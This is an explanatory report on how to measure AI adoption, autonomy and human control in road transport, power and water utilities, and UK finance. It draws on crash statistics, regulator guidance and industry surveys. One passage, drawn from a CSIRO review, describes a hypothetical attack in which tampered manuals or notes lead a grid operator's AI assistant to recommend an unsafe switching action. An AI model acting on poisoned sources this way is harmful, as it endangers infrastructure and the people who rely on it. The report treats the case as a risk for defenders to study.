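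The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. For injury crashes, the reductions were about 81 percent in Phoenix and 76 percent in San Francisco. This suggests that much of the gap between the cities comes from how often people report minor crashes, not from how well the cars drive. Injuries made up more than half of the human drivers' recorded crashes in San Francisco but less than a third in Phoenix, where the damage threshold for a police report was also lower. In Austin, Waymo's overall rate was slightly higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes.

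For injury crashes overall, the IIHS study found an 81 percent reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82 percent. The underlying rates differ much more. Waymo's figures imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for its own cars, while the IIHS figures are 1.5 and 0.3. Adding unreported crashes explains part of the difference, and the two analyses also cover different years and cities. The similar reductions make it less likely that Waymo's choice of method produced the result, although both analyses depend on Waymo's own mileage figures.

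Other objections concern how to interpret the comparison. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could have been hurt. The researchers note that this biases the comparison statistically but could also be a real benefit, unless empty taxis add enough traffic to cancel it. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo drives as well as a careful person. The study also did not match vehicles by type or time of day, so Waymo's newer cars may have had an advantage over an older human-driven fleet.

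The result also cannot be generalized to all level 4 vehicles. Cruise, another robotaxi company, operated at the same level but published no comparable mileage. It stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Remote staff can assist Waymo's cars, and the federal data do not distinguish between staff who give advice and those who steer, so researchers cannot tell how much human control contributed to the results.

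### Supervisors who were not watching

In 2018, a level 4 Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver behind the wheel was not watching the road. The car nominally had more human control than a driverless Waymo, because the driver could have braked or steered at any time, but the driver was not paying enough attention to exercise that control. The SAE level does not reflect the driver's attention, since the car would have been level 4 whether the driver was alert, distracted or absent.

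The same weakness affects ordinary drivers at level 2. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that supervising partial automation is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. NHTSA investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system, in which an attentive driver could have noticed the hazard and responded. It found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled the software in December 2023 to strengthen its warnings and checks.

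These cases do not show that level 4 is safer than level 2. The Autopilot investigation identified a way people get hurt, but it did not establish how often this happens per mile compared with similar driving without Autopilot. The Waymo studies report crash rates, but only for one company's cars in selected cities. A fair test would compare level 2 and level 4 cars on the same roads, with complete crash reporting and mileage for both. It would also record whether the level 2 drivers were watching the road, because an average across all drivers could hide a large difference between attentive and inattentive ones.

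### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are much harder to study than injuries because they are so rare. The rule T ≈ 3/λ from the section on engineering standards applies here, with λ as the number of deaths per mile and T as the number of miles without a death. For a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the US rate in 2013:

**T ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles**

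A company whose cars drove that far without a death could be 95 percent confident that their death rate was below the benchmark. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would need five years to cover the distance. If one person died, even in a crash that was not the car's fault, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

That is the most favourable case, because it assumes few or no deaths. Suppose a system's true death rate is 20 percent below the benchmark, which would save thousands of lives a year if every car in the US used it. Researchers would need more than 10 billion miles of driving to have a good chance of showing any improvement, because chance can easily hide a difference that size when there are few deaths.

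The Waymo crashes that IIHS studied included no deaths, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and none about a third of the time. Waymo's later total of 271 million miles is much more informative, but its headline result combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a separate death rate.

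A difference from human drivers can be shown much sooner with injury crashes than with fatal ones. Given the human injury-crash rate in the IIHS study, two million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show a lower rate with 95 percent confidence. But a system could prevent many minor injuries and still be bad at avoiding fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, when human drivers would have done so about 22 times. The overall result is strong, but it does not establish that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes involving cyclists. There were three such crashes, and the confidence interval runs from 62 percent fewer than human drivers to almost four times as many.

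Most critical systems have much less exposure than cars. Suppose 50 nuclear reactors used AI in a protection function, and regulators wanted to show that it caused fewer than one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years. They would need 30,000 reactor-years without such an accident, which would take the 50 reactors 600 years. After ten years, a perfect record would show only that the rate was probably below one per 167 reactor-years, which is 60 times the target rate.

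Software updates and concentration make a long safe record even weaker evidence. Regulators in these sectors therefore cannot wait for accident rates to confirm their grades. They have to use warning signs that are more common than accidents, such as unnecessary shutdowns, failed tests and cases where an operator corrected the AI.

### California's freeway restriction

California acted on warning signs of this kind in November 2026. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the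 cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. A widely shared video had also shown a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted.

*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers Waymo's commercial service and its driverless testing. It will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving across the US. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

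None of these incidents would change the injury statistics. They would not appear in the federal crash data either, because the Standing General Order defines a crash as a physical impact. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, saying this would add to the burden on companies. A researcher using only the federal data could have missed the evidence that persuaded California to act.

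The restriction is compatible with the finding that Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes. According to an earlier edition of Waymo's safety data page, its human benchmark covers surface streets, which exclude freeways. Waymo also limits its stated comparison to those streets. The IIHS study excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of safety at a freeway construction site, where workers may be on foot near fast traffic.

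Waiting for injuries would also have been a poor way to discover the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 500 such incursions kills a worker and that the fleet makes 20 a year. The fleet would then kill one worker every 25 years on average, so the crash record would probably show no deaths for a long time. If the fleet grew tenfold without a fix, it would kill one every two and a half years on average.

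One argument against the restriction is that human drivers also enter closed lanes, and some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will now travel with a human driver instead. To weigh this, California would need to know how often Waymo and human drivers enter construction closures per freeway mile, and how often each has a serious crash. But three cars entering the same closure suggest a shared software fault, which can affect the whole fleet until the company fixes it, whereas suspending a careless person's licence removes only one driver from the road.

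## Electricity and water: unrecorded AI use and the return to manual operation

US road regulators know which companies run driverless cars and require them to report crashes. Few electricity and water regulators have comparable knowledge or reporting rules for AI. A utility may not know which of its machines contain AI, in which case nobody can grade its degree of AI adoption. Many industrial companies also do not know how long they could run a plant without its control computers. Unless a utility knows this, nobody can tell whether its human control is real or nominal.

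### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller that opens a sluice gate or the screens in a grid control room. Most of it follows fixed rules and is automation rather than AI.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes where AI has entered OT or could do so. CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It divides a plant into layers, here in simplified form:

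| Layer | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, motors, valves | The devices supply data for training models |
| Local controllers | Small computers that each run one process | A small model detects faults, balances loads or keeps equipment in a safe state |
| Local supervision | Control-room screens and the systems behind them | A model detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
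| Site-wide supervision | Systems that store plant data and plan work | A model predicts maintenance needs or recommends actions to operators |
| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and AI agents streamline office work or analyse data from the plant |

The layer a model runs in is a poor guide to depth of adoption. Suppose a model on an office computer forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand, and planners use the forecast to decide which power stations to start tonight. If the forecast is far too low, the grid could be short of power in the morning. A model inside a turbine's controller is closer to the machinery, but less depends on it if all it does is flag a noisy bearing.

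### Four oversight modes

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of human oversight for critical infrastructure and give a use for each. Three are the familiar human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop modes.

| Mode | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation, though the AI works within preset safety limits | Balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, or stopping an electrical failure from spreading |
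| Human on the loop | Monitor the AI and override it if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service or reconfiguring the network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for when to escalate a decision | Large failures, cyberattacks and disaster recovery |

In the first example, as in an emergency shutdown, waiting for approval would be more dangerous than acting without it. On a 50 hertz grid, one cycle of alternating current takes 20 milliseconds, while a person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal. Long before AI, engineers solved the same problem with protective relays, which disconnect a faulty line by a fixed rule. People control a relay by choosing its settings in advance, and they can control a fast AI in a similar way by limiting what it may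 do. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation here only if the design and its safeguards ensure safety.

The fourth mode overlaps with the other three. People have to set goals and limits for an AI that balances loads in milliseconds, so they are both out of the loop and in command. Sharma and Pursiainen describe the modes as complementary and expect a system to run several at once or switch between them.

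Their placement of predictive maintenance is also debatable. An engineer usually has days or weeks to deal with a worn bearing and can approve each job, which would put the human in the loop. CISA describes predictive maintenance this way, with the AI making recommendations and people acting on them. Two utilities with the same software could choose different modes and both be using the scheme correctly.

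Switching modes is the harder problem. AI struggles with events unlike its training data, so Sharma and Pursiainen give people the leading role in a crisis, though they acknowledge that stress and too much information make people's decisions worse at such times. If an AI runs the system in normal conditions, operators have to take over in a crisis with little recent practice. The scheme requires a timely transfer of control, but a mode can appear on a chart without anyone having tried it.

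### GridOptions and the design of advice

One way to keep operators in practice is to give them advice they have to think about. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) set out a design for power grids, railways and air traffic management. The group includes staff of the grid operators TenneT and RTE and the Swiss railway SBB, but nobody from an air traffic operator.

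In their design, an AI assistant reads the state of the network, forecasts problems and helps the operator decide what to do. The assistant learns from the operator's feedback, and other software monitors it for anomalies. Finally, a regulatory officer checks the decision against agreed standards. This check could work for a timetable that planners draw up a week ahead, but an officer probably couldn't complete it in the few minutes that may be available when a power line is overloaded, unless software did most of the checking.

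The framework is a design, not an experiment, but it draws on GridOptions, a tool already in use. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It gives control-room operators a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one action to accept or reject. If a line is about to overload, such a tool might show that rerouting power through another substation is cheap but leaves little spare capacity, while paying a power station to reduce its output is expensive but safer.

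On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the tool from level 4 (one suggestion) to about level 3 (a few options). The change matters more than a single step would imply, because an operator can approve one suggestion without thinking but has to compare several to choose one. Comparing options may also keep the operator's knowledge of the grid fresh. The tool can still mislead by leaving out the best action, which a busy operator may not think of. Researchers could test for this by removing the best option in some simulator runs and counting how often operators find it anyway.

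Leyli-abadi and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal by Marot and others, in which the AI sends an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This would give people more time to take over, but it would not help when the AI has high confidence in a wrong action.

### The 2025 guidance on human decisions, fallback and inventories

The agencies' guidance is voluntary. Companies contributed to it, including the oil company BP and several firms that sell security products, such as Darktrace, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks.

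CISA and its partners advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI does change the control logic, they suggest adding points where a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Their firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

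Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The utility should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before this happens, and its emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

Conventional automation and manual operation are very different fallbacks. If the AI that doses chlorine at a water plant fails, the plant could return to an engineer's fixed rule within seconds, without anyone touching the valve. That only works if the company has kept the old controller and updated its settings as the plant changed. Manual operation requires someone on site who knows how far to turn the valve. The phrase "reverts to non-AI operation" in a company's safety plan could refer to either fallback.

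In the guidance, the agencies ask utilities to list their AI components and also the other components that rely on them. The second list comes closer to measuring depth because it shows what would be affected if the AI gave a wrong answer. The agencies also want utilities to log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, so that an investigator could tell whether a person or the AI opened a breaker.

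Even a complete inventory would not show whether people can catch the AI's errors. That depends partly on how many false alarms they see, which CISA asks operators to compare with the number of true ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 checks on a company's generators, five of them on a generator that is about to fail. The model detects the problem in four of those five checks and raises a false alarm in 2 percent of the other 995, or about 20 times. Only about one alarm in six is real, despite the seemingly low false alarm rate. An engineer who has investigated several healthy generators in a row may dismiss the next alarm.

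The guidance is weaker in its example, a fictional assessment of AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It lists only one risk, that the company could replace equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse. The measures of success are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and 10 percent better equipment effectiveness. None would show whether staff had stopped inspecting generators themselves, although the same document warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills.

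### AI that nobody has recorded

An inventory can include only the AI that a utility knows about. According to CISA, some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection for it to work. A utility that replaces an old controller with a newer one may therefore adopt AI without deciding to. The agencies advise buyers to demand details of the AI in each product, including where the supplier hosts the model and how to switch it off.

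Staff are the other source of unrecorded AI use. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, uses the term "shadow AI" for AI that people use at work without approval, documentation, risk assessment or security review. For example, an engineer might paste an error message from a pump controller into a public chatbot and follow its advice, and the company's records would show only the repair. The review gives reasons to expect such use in critical infrastructure, but does not measure how common it is at utilities.

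It also describes a hypothetical case in which a grid company records that it uses an AI assistant but not how the assistant influences decisions. The company gives its operators a vendor-supplied assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the network. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, which leads the assistant to recommend a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator accepts it because they are tired, short of time and working with incomplete information. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the recovery.

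An assessor would have recorded this assistant as advisory, with a human in the loop, but the operator had only nominal control. Thapa and colleagues call this a failure of "control authority". They also warn of concentration, and unrecorded AI use hides both concentration and depth of adoption.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares the spread of AI with utilities' gradual connection of their systems to the internet, which began in the 1990s. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks since. The report predicts that AI will displace workers over time, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene or reverse course.

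New York has begun to collect some of the missing information. Its Public Service Commission will require utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026), which calls the rule one of the first of its kind in the US. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports the regulators' concern that AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure. Utilities already use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers (King, 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*). These uses differ greatly in depth. A bad customer service chatbot would mostly annoy people, but a bad outage model could send repair crews to the wrong district.

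Self-reporting, inventories and the questionnaires that statisticians use to measure breadth can all miss AI uses. A company could estimate how many it has missed with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A utility could similarly compare two lists of AI uses, one from an anonymous staff survey and one from network logs, which CISA already advises utilities to keep for AI services.

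Suppose the survey finds 20 uses, the logs show 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The survey found 12 of the 30 uses in the logs, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all uses, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 38, so about 12 uses remain unrecorded. The estimate assumes that a use missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. An engineer's secret use of a chatbot on a private phone would probably be missing from both, so the true number would be higher.

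### Running a plant by hand for more than 48 hours

Manual operation matters most when the conventional control system has failed too, for example after a cyberattack, but it may also matter in a long blackout. Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI depends on electricity, water and telecommunications, while the utilities that supply them increasingly depend on AI. Data centres have backup generators, but a grid company whose AI runs in a distant data centre could lose the connection when it needs help to restore power.

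The best recent figures on manual operation come from an industry source, the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. It surveyed 696 people who work in industrial security and asked whether their critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 15 percent said they were fully capable of this, 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know.

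Excluding respondents who did not know, a quarter were fully capable of manual operation and more than half were partially capable, so the survey does not show that 85 percent of plants would stop. The high share of "don't know" answers may also reflect who answered. Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, an article on an insurance news site, calls them industrial security professionals, some of whom might not know what the plant's operators can do.

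The answers are also opinions, not test results. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, so they benefit if companies worry about attacks. The respondents came from industry in general, so the figures do not describe electricity and water separately. The question was also not about AI, and a plant that lost its AI could carry on under conventional control without anyone running it by hand.

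But 48 hours is a fairly easy test. According to Hinton, the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31 percent of the ransomware incidents that respondents reported, and for one to three months in another 11 percent. A crew that can manage two days of manual operation by working double shifts could not keep that up for a month.

Senior executives were more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all of those who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT. Thirty-eight percent expected to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62 percent expected to manage for a time on manual controls. Their answers do not directly contradict the practitioners', because an attack on office computers might leave the plant's control system intact. SANS did not say how many executives responded.

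Still, few of the executives had much evidence for their confidence. Only 14 percent reported routine technical tests of their defences. Office IT security staff had to attend emergency exercises in 83 percent of programmes, but plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to do the manual work, had to attend in only 58 percent.

In an earlier survey, from 2023, SANS found that 56 percent of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The 15 percent figure is based on a much stricter standard, being able to keep production going for more than two days, so the two results do not show a decline. Depending on the definition, a regulator could cite SANS to report that most plants have a manual fallback or that few do.

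A shortage of equipment or staff can limit manual operation as much as a lack of skill. In the 2026 survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Fifty-eight percent expected to become unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and only 10 percent said they could continue indefinitely. A company with skilled operators can therefore still lose control of its plant if only the vendor can supply or repair the equipment.

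### Skill after AI: the Polish colonoscopy study

None of these surveys can show whether using AI makes people worse at working without it. The closest measured evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues analysed colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that helps doctors detect growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

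| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth (95 percent confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. All 19 doctors were experienced, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the drop.

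The result is striking because the AI only helped the doctor see, while the doctor still moved the camera and decided what to remove. On most scales of human control, this is one of the safest uses of AI. If the study is right, even such limited AI can reduce people's ability to work without it, and a scale based only on who decides and who acts would not measure that loss.

However, the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that trends over time, seasonal variation or a different mix of patients could explain the fall. The mix of patients is a particular concern once AI is available, because doctors might use it for the patients they consider most likely to have adenomas. The examinations without AI would then find fewer adenomas even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

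The confidence interval may also be too narrow. It matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent, but 19 doctors performed them, and each doctor's results tend to be similar. If a few doctors with high detection rates did fewer of the later examinations, the average rate would fall even if no doctor got worse.

Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost skill in the usual sense. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have become used to the machine's prompts and searched less carefully without them. That would matter just as much to the patient, but a reminder or a week of practice might correct it, whereas lost knowledge would take longer to rebuild. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, uses Norway's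 national quality registry to examine whether doctors gain or lose skill over time, measured by the share of examinations that find a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

The result could understate the problem at a power company, because the Polish doctors still did hundreds of examinations without AI, while a grid operator might go years without managing an emergency unaided. It could also overstate the problem, because grid operators can practise emergencies in simulators and their work depends less on spotting a small shape on a screen.

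Utilities could run a better study than the Polish colonoscopy study, whose result is uncertain because of differences in season and patients. A grid company could randomly assign some crews to work with an AI adviser for six months and others to work without it, then test all of them in a simulator with the adviser switched off. This would keep differences in season or in the difficulty of the emergencies from affecting the comparison.

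Regular drills would also let a company measure how often its crews fail to take over manually, instead of relying on opinion. It would need about 60 drills without a failure to be 95 percent confident that crews fail in fewer than one takeover in 20, by the same rule that gives the number of miles a driverless car needs. With six crews that each practise twice a year, that would take five years. The count should start again if the company changes the AI or the crews' other duties enough to affect how they take over.

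## Finance: surveys that count AI use and automated decisions

Financial supervisors collect some of the information that most electricity and water regulators lack. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which between them supervise banks, insurers and investment firms in the UK, have surveyed firms about AI four times since 2019. In the two latest surveys, they asked how much AI firms use and how far it makes decisions without people. Finance is also a critical system, because a failure at a large bank or payment company can leave people unable to pay for food or rent.

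### The surveys of 2024 and 2026

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) draws on answers from 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Insurers had the highest share, at 95 percent, and financial market infrastructure firms, such as exchanges, had the lowest, at 57 percent. The infrastructure firms were among only 31 respondents from outside banking and insurance, so a few different answers could have changed their figure a lot.

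The successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Wraight (2026) gives further results in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. "Materiality" is a firm's own rating of how much a use of AI matters, and a "third-party" system is one that an outside supplier mostly developed or deployed.

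| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of all AI uses | 33% | 39% |
| Third-party share of highly material AI uses | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the three largest cloud suppliers | 73% of suppliers named | 79% of reported relationships |
| Highest grade of autonomy | 2% of AI uses make decisions fully autonomously | 2% of firms have broadly autonomous agents |

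Highly material uses fell from 16 to 7 percent of the AI uses in the survey, but Wraight reports that their number rose. The total number of uses must therefore have more than doubled. Firms reported many new minor uses, and more firms took part. Finance has probably become more dependent on AI for important work, though a supervisor who looked only at the share might conclude the opposite.

The regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly because the respondents and the scope changed. The 2024 report does not state how many firms received the questionnaire, so readers cannot calculate its response rate. In July 2026, the law firm Burges Salmon was still encouraging firms to complete the new, voluntary survey in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). Firms that don't use AI have less reason to respond, so the true share of users may be lower than the published one.

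The long questionnaire introduced further selection because only 105 of the 196 respondents completed it. Of those 105 firms, 80 percent (84 firms) had deployed AI agents. The share among all 196 could be anywhere from 43 percent, if none of the other 91 had agents, to 89 percent, if all of them did.

### Use cases and exposure

The 2024 survey counted "use cases", such as fraud detection or customer support. Counting use cases is a reasonable way to find out where firms apply AI, but it does not measure exposure. Suppose a bank has two use cases. A chatbot answers 200 questions a day from staff about their holiday allowance, and a fraud model checks five million card payments a day, blocking any that look suspicious. Half of the bank's use cases make automated decisions, but the fraud model handles more than 99.99 percent of the combined questions and payments.

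The finding that 2 percent of use cases were fully autonomous is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions people leave to AI, because those use cases could handle most of the sector's transactions or hardly any. The 2024 report also gives no figures for errors or losses, so researchers cannot use it to test whether more autonomous systems cause more harm.

A few firms heavily influence any percentage of use cases. In 2024, the median firm had nine use cases, while the median large international bank had 49. In 2026, the ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43 percent of all reported systems. Firms may also count their systems differently. If those ten firms had each split every system into two entries, for example by listing fraud models for cards and bank transfers separately, their share would have risen to 60 percent without any change in the software.

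### Semi-autonomous decisions

According to the Bank of England, 55 percent of use cases in 2024 had some degree of automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". Read literally, this means that about 13 percent of all use cases were semi-autonomous. But the 24 percent could also be a share of all use cases, like the 2 percent that were fully autonomous. It is also unclear whether the numbers are percentages of use cases at all, because the chart's caption describes them as percentages of firms.

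The definition leaves even more room for judgement. A semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions by itself but is designed to involve human oversight for "critical or ambiguous" ones. Each firm judges which decisions those are. One bank might send one in ten loan applications to a person and another one in a thousand, and both could call their systems semi-autonomous.

A common way to find ambiguous cases is to pick those in which the model has low confidence. Suppose a model decides 10,000 loan applications and gets 100 wrong. The 500 decisions with the lowest confidence go to a loan officer, and 30 of the errors are among them. Even if the officer corrects all 30, the other 70 go through unreviewed because the model's confidence in them was too high for referral. In the formula from the first section, c (the chance that a person catches an error in time) therefore cannot exceed 0.3,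 however good the loan officer is. To find errors among the remaining decisions, the bank would have to check a random sample of them.

The 2026 survey graded agents instead, and firms could report more than one grade:

| What the firm's agents do | Firms in the full survey |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
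| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The second and third of these grades could be in the wrong order. An agent that refunds any disputed charge below £20 acts within a predefined rule, possibly without anyone approving any of the refunds. An agent with conditional autonomy might need a person's approval for everything important, so people would have more control over what it does even though it is free to attempt more.

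The 2 percent figure represents about two firms. It cannot show whether autonomy has grown since 2024, because the 2 percent reported that year referred to use cases of any kind of AI. DIGIT's finding that no more than 9 percent of firms use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, or plan to within a year, has the same limitation. The finding is reassuring about agents, but a third of firms already used AI for fraud detection in 2024, and a fraud model can delay a payment without being an agent.

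### Materiality and reliance on suppliers

The materiality rating is closer to a measure of depth, because it reflects how many customers a model affects and how important the model is to business decisions. However, the definition also emphasizes the firm's own solvency and financial performance. Suppose 200 firms use the same service to check the identity of new customers. Each firm could reasonably rate the service as low, since the firm could do without new customers for a few days. If the service failed, people across the country could not open an account. Adding up the 200 ratings would not reveal this, since each would still be low.

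Firms also rate systems that they do not always understand. In 2026, 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI, compared with 77 percent for systems they had built themselves. For third-party systems, 81 percent relied on vendor assurances and contracts. This matters more as suppliers provide more of the important systems. By 2026, they provided just over half of the highly material ones.

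The share of the three largest suppliers, the usual figure for concentration, is weaker evidence than it appears because it counts how often firms name a supplier, not how much work the supplier does. In 2024, firms listed their top three suppliers of cloud services, models and data. The three most common names made up 73 percent of those listed for cloud services, 44 percent for models (up from 18 percent in 2022) and 33 percent for data.

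Two invented groups of ten banks show how counting supplier names can mislead. In the first group, every bank runs nearly all its work on supplier X and also names two small suppliers that no other bank uses. X accounts for ten of the 30 names, and the top three suppliers account for 12, or 40 percent. In the second group, every bank divides its work equally between the same three suppliers, so the top three account for 100 percent. If X fails, all ten banks in the first group stop almost completely, whereas each bank in the second group loses a third of its capacity if one supplier fails. The top-three share nevertheless makes the second group look much more concentrated.

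Even specialists have confused how often firms name a supplier with how much they use it. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) attributes about three-quarters of cloud "usage" to the top three providers in the 2024 survey, although the firms had only named their suppliers.

The British Treasury has nevertheless acted on the general concern by designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. This is sensible even without a precise measure of concentration, because the regime concerns how well these suppliers withstand disruption. But a bank's AI can also depend on a model developer, and none of the designated companies is mainly one.

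### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It surveyed its members for an October 2025 report requested by South Africa, which then held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year.

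The report proposes a long list of indicators, some of which measure a risk directly while others are proxies. The main ones for adoption, concentration and control are as follows:

| What authorities want to know | Proposed indicator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How firms use AI | An inventory of uses by activity, type of AI and materiality | Authorities and firms define AI differently |
| How far firms depend on suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties provide | Firms classify modified models differently |
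| How concentrated the suppliers are | Number of critical AI services that rely on one supplier or a closely connected group | Firms may not know their suppliers' suppliers |
| Whether firms might all react alike | Number of firms using each common model or source of training data | Using the same model does not always mean making the same decisions |
| How much AI decides | Use of human-in-the-loop arrangements and automated decisions | An approval step may provide only nominal control |

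The second difficulty affects the British figures. If a bank buys a language model and adjusts it with its own data, it may report the result as either "third-party" or "internally developed". Part of the rise in third-party AI from 33 to 39 percent could come from such choices, especially since a few large firms report so many of the systems. The third indicator would be more useful than a top-three share, since it counts the important services that would fail together. But supervisors would need to know which services are critical, and the Financial Stability Board acknowledges that surveys alone may not show this. The Board also found little evidence that authorities assess in depth how easily a firm could replace an AI supplier.

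Correlated behaviour is the hardest to measure. Suppose 30 investment funds use the same model to analyse the news, and it wrongly classifies a central bank's statement as a sign of higher interest rates. All 30 might sell bonds within a minute, and the falling price could trigger more selling by other funds. The Financial Stability Board states that there are not yet any direct indicators of this danger, such as a measure of how AI models interact. It also found little evidence so far that AI has affected markets in this way.

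The concern has become more prominent as firms adopt agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that agents could amplify market volatility when many respond to similar information. Human traders also panic together, so a fair test of whether agents add to volatility would compare markets with more and less AI under similar conditions.

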